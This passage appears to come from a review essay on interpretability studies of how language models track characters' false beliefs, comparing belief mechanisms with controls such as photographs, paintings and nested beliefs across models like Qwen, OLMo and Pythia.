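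All these tests used stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its failures. Each container in these stories is filled only once, so a character may not know what it holds but never has a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, where characters such as Noor do have false beliefs.

A model could get Sally's story right by looking up what it has stored about Sally, as in the lookback account, or by detecting that some representation is out of date and giving the old location, as in Sahin's. A story with two locations can't easily distinguish these methods. Suppose Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box and later to a drawer. Sally leaves before the first move and Tom leaves between the two. Both have outdated beliefs, but Sally should look in the basket and Tom in the box, so detecting that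 a representation is out of date isn't enough to answer correctly about both.

A model could use both methods, since Sahin and Prakash's group studied the same Qwen model. OLMo 2 13B may rely mainly on detecting a mismatch, which would fit its errors about where Marta thinks the wine is.

### Which steps need a mind

Little in the binding and answer lookbacks seems specific to minds. Models also need labels to read "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", and Steele and colleagues cite earlier work that found such labels keep each object paired with its colour. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used a related form of patching on a non-social task, which describes where objects are and includes "put" operations that move them. It found four groups of attention heads responsible for much of the model's behaviour.

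The visibility lookback is a better candidate, because working out what someone knows from what they can see is central to the false belief task. Models do use this information. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* tested two Qwen models and Mistral-7B on stories in which two people paint the same cup in different colours and an observer sees only one of the painters. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the models' answers about the observer's belief in about 99 per cent of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about what the observer saw changed the answer in none of the Qwen cases and 5 per cent of the Mistral cases.

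GPT-4o-mini also usually took account of both a character's stated belief and what the character later saw. When a character was said to believe that an object was one colour and then saw somebody paint it another, the model gave the new colour 91 per cent of the time. When the character didn't see the object being painted, the model gave the original colour 84 per cent of the time.

But a camera can also fail to record an event. A story could include a sentence saying that the camera above the counter covers Carla's work but not Bob's, followed by a question about what the recording shows. If copying the activations of that sentence changed answers about Bob's beliefs as well as answers about the recording, the visibility lookback would be a general mechanism for tracking what information reaches where.

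Steele and colleagues found some evidence for this in Qwen2.5-14B. They had the model infer the contents of paintings as well as beliefs, and trained a subspace to control its answers about inferred beliefs. The same subspace controlled its answers about inferred paintings almost completely (0.996, where 1 is full control). This partly addresses the worry that their earlier transfer results arose because the texts stated every colour. However, the result comes from one model and concerns where the model represents a colour after inferring it. The steps it uses to infer what a person saw could still differ from those it uses to infer what a painting shows.

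If belief were a special case for these models, subspaces trained on belief should transfer unusually badly to other contexts. In the three models that Steele and colleagues compared, it was the subspaces for painting that transferred less well than the others. Any study that compares beliefs only with pictures therefore calls for caution, because a difference between them could come from something unusual about pictures. Written records, such as a log or a bus schedule, would be a useful second control.

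An experiment in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show a separate mechanism for beliefs. It tested models on facts that somebody gets wrong. For example, the text states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, and the model has to report either his belief or the fact. Setting one attention head in Pythia-1B to zero lowered accuracy on beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent but left accuracy on the facts at 71 per cent. Setting three other heads to zero lowered accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100 per cent.

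This is a clear double dissociation, but the heads may separate copying from recall, and they probably don't separate minds from other things. To report James's belief, the model only has to copy "Los Angeles" from the text, but to report the fact, it has to recall "New Jersey" from its training and resist copying. Replacing James with a misprinted guidebook would test this explanation. Pythia-1B also learned to report beliefs before it learned to keep to the facts, which makes sense if copying is easier. When Rivière and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on the 192 passages, what characters saw made almost no difference to its answers, so the head is unlikely to be part of a mechanism for inferring false beliefs.

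*Mechanist* is also the name of the AI agent system that generated the hypotheses and ran the experiments, using Claude Opus 4.7. People set its research objectives and could guide later rounds. The system includes an agent that checks the results, but independent replication would be more reassuring.

### Desires, actions and nested beliefs

All of Sahin's findings are compatible with the distinct-mechanism explanation. The photograph task controls for only one part of theory of mind, because a photograph can be out of date but has no desires or intentions and doesn't act on what it shows. The heads used for both beliefs and photographs could pass information to other components that are used only for people.

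One place to look for such components is in how a model predicts actions. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. One subspace fully controlled which colour the model reported but had no effect on its prediction of who would get the object. Another fully controlled the predicted recipient but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3-3B. A model may likewise use one subspace to report what Sally thinks and another to predict where she will look, but this kind of separation isn't specific to minds, since it also appears with a sorting rule that has nothing to do with them. The right control for "Where will Sally look?" would be a question about a machine that acts on outdated information, such as where a delivery robot with an old address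 will go.

Nested beliefs have received more attention. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* includes a second-order test in which Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 9 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent. A prompt that set out the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, raised the base version's accuracy to 99 per cent. The base version could apparently build the nested belief from simpler steps when prompted.

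Interventions gave different results in the two models. In the instruction-tuned model, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs had 90 per cent of its usual effect on nested ones, and a subspace trained on nested beliefs had its full effect on ordinary ones. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, separate subspaces selected the nested and ordinary beliefs, and neither worked on the other kind. By itself, the base model's result would suggest an additional mechanism for reasoning about what people believe about each other's beliefs.

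Steele and colleagues found the same combination for a painting of a photograph and for a photograph of a painting. The nested picture shared the subspace that held the colour, with transfer of 0.93 and 0.89, but had its own subspace for selecting the colour. Nesting seems to create a new selector whether or not a mind is involved. These tests go only two levels deep, but on the EPITOME tasks GPT-3 had trouble specifically with mental states at six and seven levels.

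There seems to be no comparable circuit study of desires or intentions. Tsvilodub and colleagues combined unfulfilled desires with false beliefs in one of their localizers, so their ablations can't show whether the two depend on different units.

An unfulfilled desire is also a mismatch between a representation and the world. If Sally wants the marble in the basket and it is in the box, Sahin's middle-layer heads might respond much as they do when she wrongly believes it is in the basket. But the false belief would lead her to look in the basket, while the desire would lead her to move the marble there. To predict both actions correctly, a model needs more than a mismatch signal. That further component could be specific to minds, or it could work equally well for a thermostat, which changes the temperature when it differs from the setting.
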